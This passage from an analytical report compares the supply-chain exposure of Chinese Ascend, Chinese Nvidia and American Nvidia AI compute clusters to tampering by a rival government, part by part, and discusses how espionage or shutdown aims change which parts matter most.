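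| Part | Chinese Ascend cluster | Chinese Nvidia cluster | American Nvidia cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Designer** | Huawei. Rival: no authority. Check: only with Huawei's help | Nvidia. Rival: authority. Check: hardly | Nvidia. Rival: no authority, except over staff in China. Check: hardly |
| **Foundry** | SMIC, or TSMC for older dies. Rival: influence over TSMC only. Check: Huawei can, using its layout | TSMC. Rival: influence. Check: only Nvidia can | TSMC. Rival: no authority over its plants in Taiwan. Check: only Nvidia can |
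| **Memory** | Chinese makers, or Korean ones for about a third of 2026 chips. Rival: influence over the Korean makers. Check: hardly, for Korean HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron. Rival: authority over Micron, influence over the others. Check: hardly | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron. Rival: no authority over the HBM plants. Check: hardly |
| **Packaging** | Probably Chinese companies. Rival: no authority. Check: partly | Mostly Taiwanese companies. Rival: influence. Check: partly | Mostly Taiwanese companies. Rival: no authority in Taiwan. Check: partly |
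| **Boards and servers** | Huawei and its suppliers. Rival: little authority. Check: boards yes, chips partly | Companies from several countries. Rival: authority over the American ones. Check: boards yes, chips hardly | Taiwanese and American builders, some Chinese boards. Rival: authority over the Chinese suppliers. Check: boards yes, chips hardly |
| **Optics** | Chinese makers, perhaps with American signal processors. Rival: authority over the processors' designers. Check: partly | As for Ascend, or modules sold by Nvidia. Rival: authority over the American companies. Check: partly | Mostly Chinese makers. Rival: authority. Check: partly |
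| **Power** | Chinese makers. Rival: no authority. Check: mostly | Chinese makers. Rival: no authority. Check: mostly | Makers from several countries, including China. Rival: authority over the Chinese ones. Check: mostly |

Several cells are inferences. Huawei hasn't named its packager, there are no good figures for the Chinese share of American boards and transformers, and a smuggled Nvidia server may have passed through companies the table doesn't list.

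### Why counting cells doesn't settle the ranking

The rival has authority over at least one supplier in four rows of the table for the Chinese Nvidia cluster, three for the American cluster and one for the Ascend cluster. These counts are not a ranking, because they depend on how the table divides the equipment. The Chinese Nvidia cluster would look worse if host processors and switch chips had their own rows, and the American cluster might look worse if cooling and fire suppression had theirs.

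The parts also differ in how much an attacker could do by altering one. An altered optical module affects one link, while a malicious firmware update from Nvidia could corrupt a model across an entire cluster, and the owner might not notice for weeks.

A transformer is somewhere in between. A 10,000 kilovolt-amp unit supplies about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 5,000 accelerators if each needs 2 kilowatts including cooling. If it failed, the owner would know at once and would lose no secrets, and a spare might take over. Without one, repairs could take far longer than removing bad firmware. Anthropic reports that American manufacturers take about three years to deliver critical grid components such as transformers.

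The order of the rows therefore depends on the attacker's aim. A spy would care most about the designer, the host processor and the network equipment, and hardly at all about power. Someone who wanted to shut down a site for a year might target the transformer, or attack the local utility over the internet.

In every row, Washington has at least as much power over the suppliers of the Chinese Nvidia cluster as over those of the Ascend cluster. So however much weight each row gets, a Chinese owner who fears American tampering is safer with Ascend, unless American spies have got into Huawei or SMIC more deeply than into Nvidia's supply chain. Ascend may still be the worse purchase, because its performance and software are weaker.

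The two Nvidia clusters are harder to compare. They contain the same TSMC dies and memory from the same companies, so an agent in one of those factories could endanger both. The Chinese owner also has to worry about Nvidia as the designer, and the American owner about Chinese-made optics and power equipment. On the public evidence, theft and hidden corruption are a worse problem for the Chinese owner, because Nvidia does control the firmware on every chip, while the claims of spying through optical modules and transformers are weak. The gap is smaller for a shutdown, and the American owner may be worse off where a site has no spare for a Chinese-made part.

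Comparing the Ascend cluster with the American one is even harder, because neither government has authority over the company that designs the other's accelerator or the foundry that makes most of its new dies. Washington would have to infiltrate Huawei or SMIC, and Beijing would have to infiltrate Nvidia or TSMC. The table can't show which is easier. Beijing does have authority over companies that supply American optics, boards and power equipment, but these are mostly the parts with less reach.
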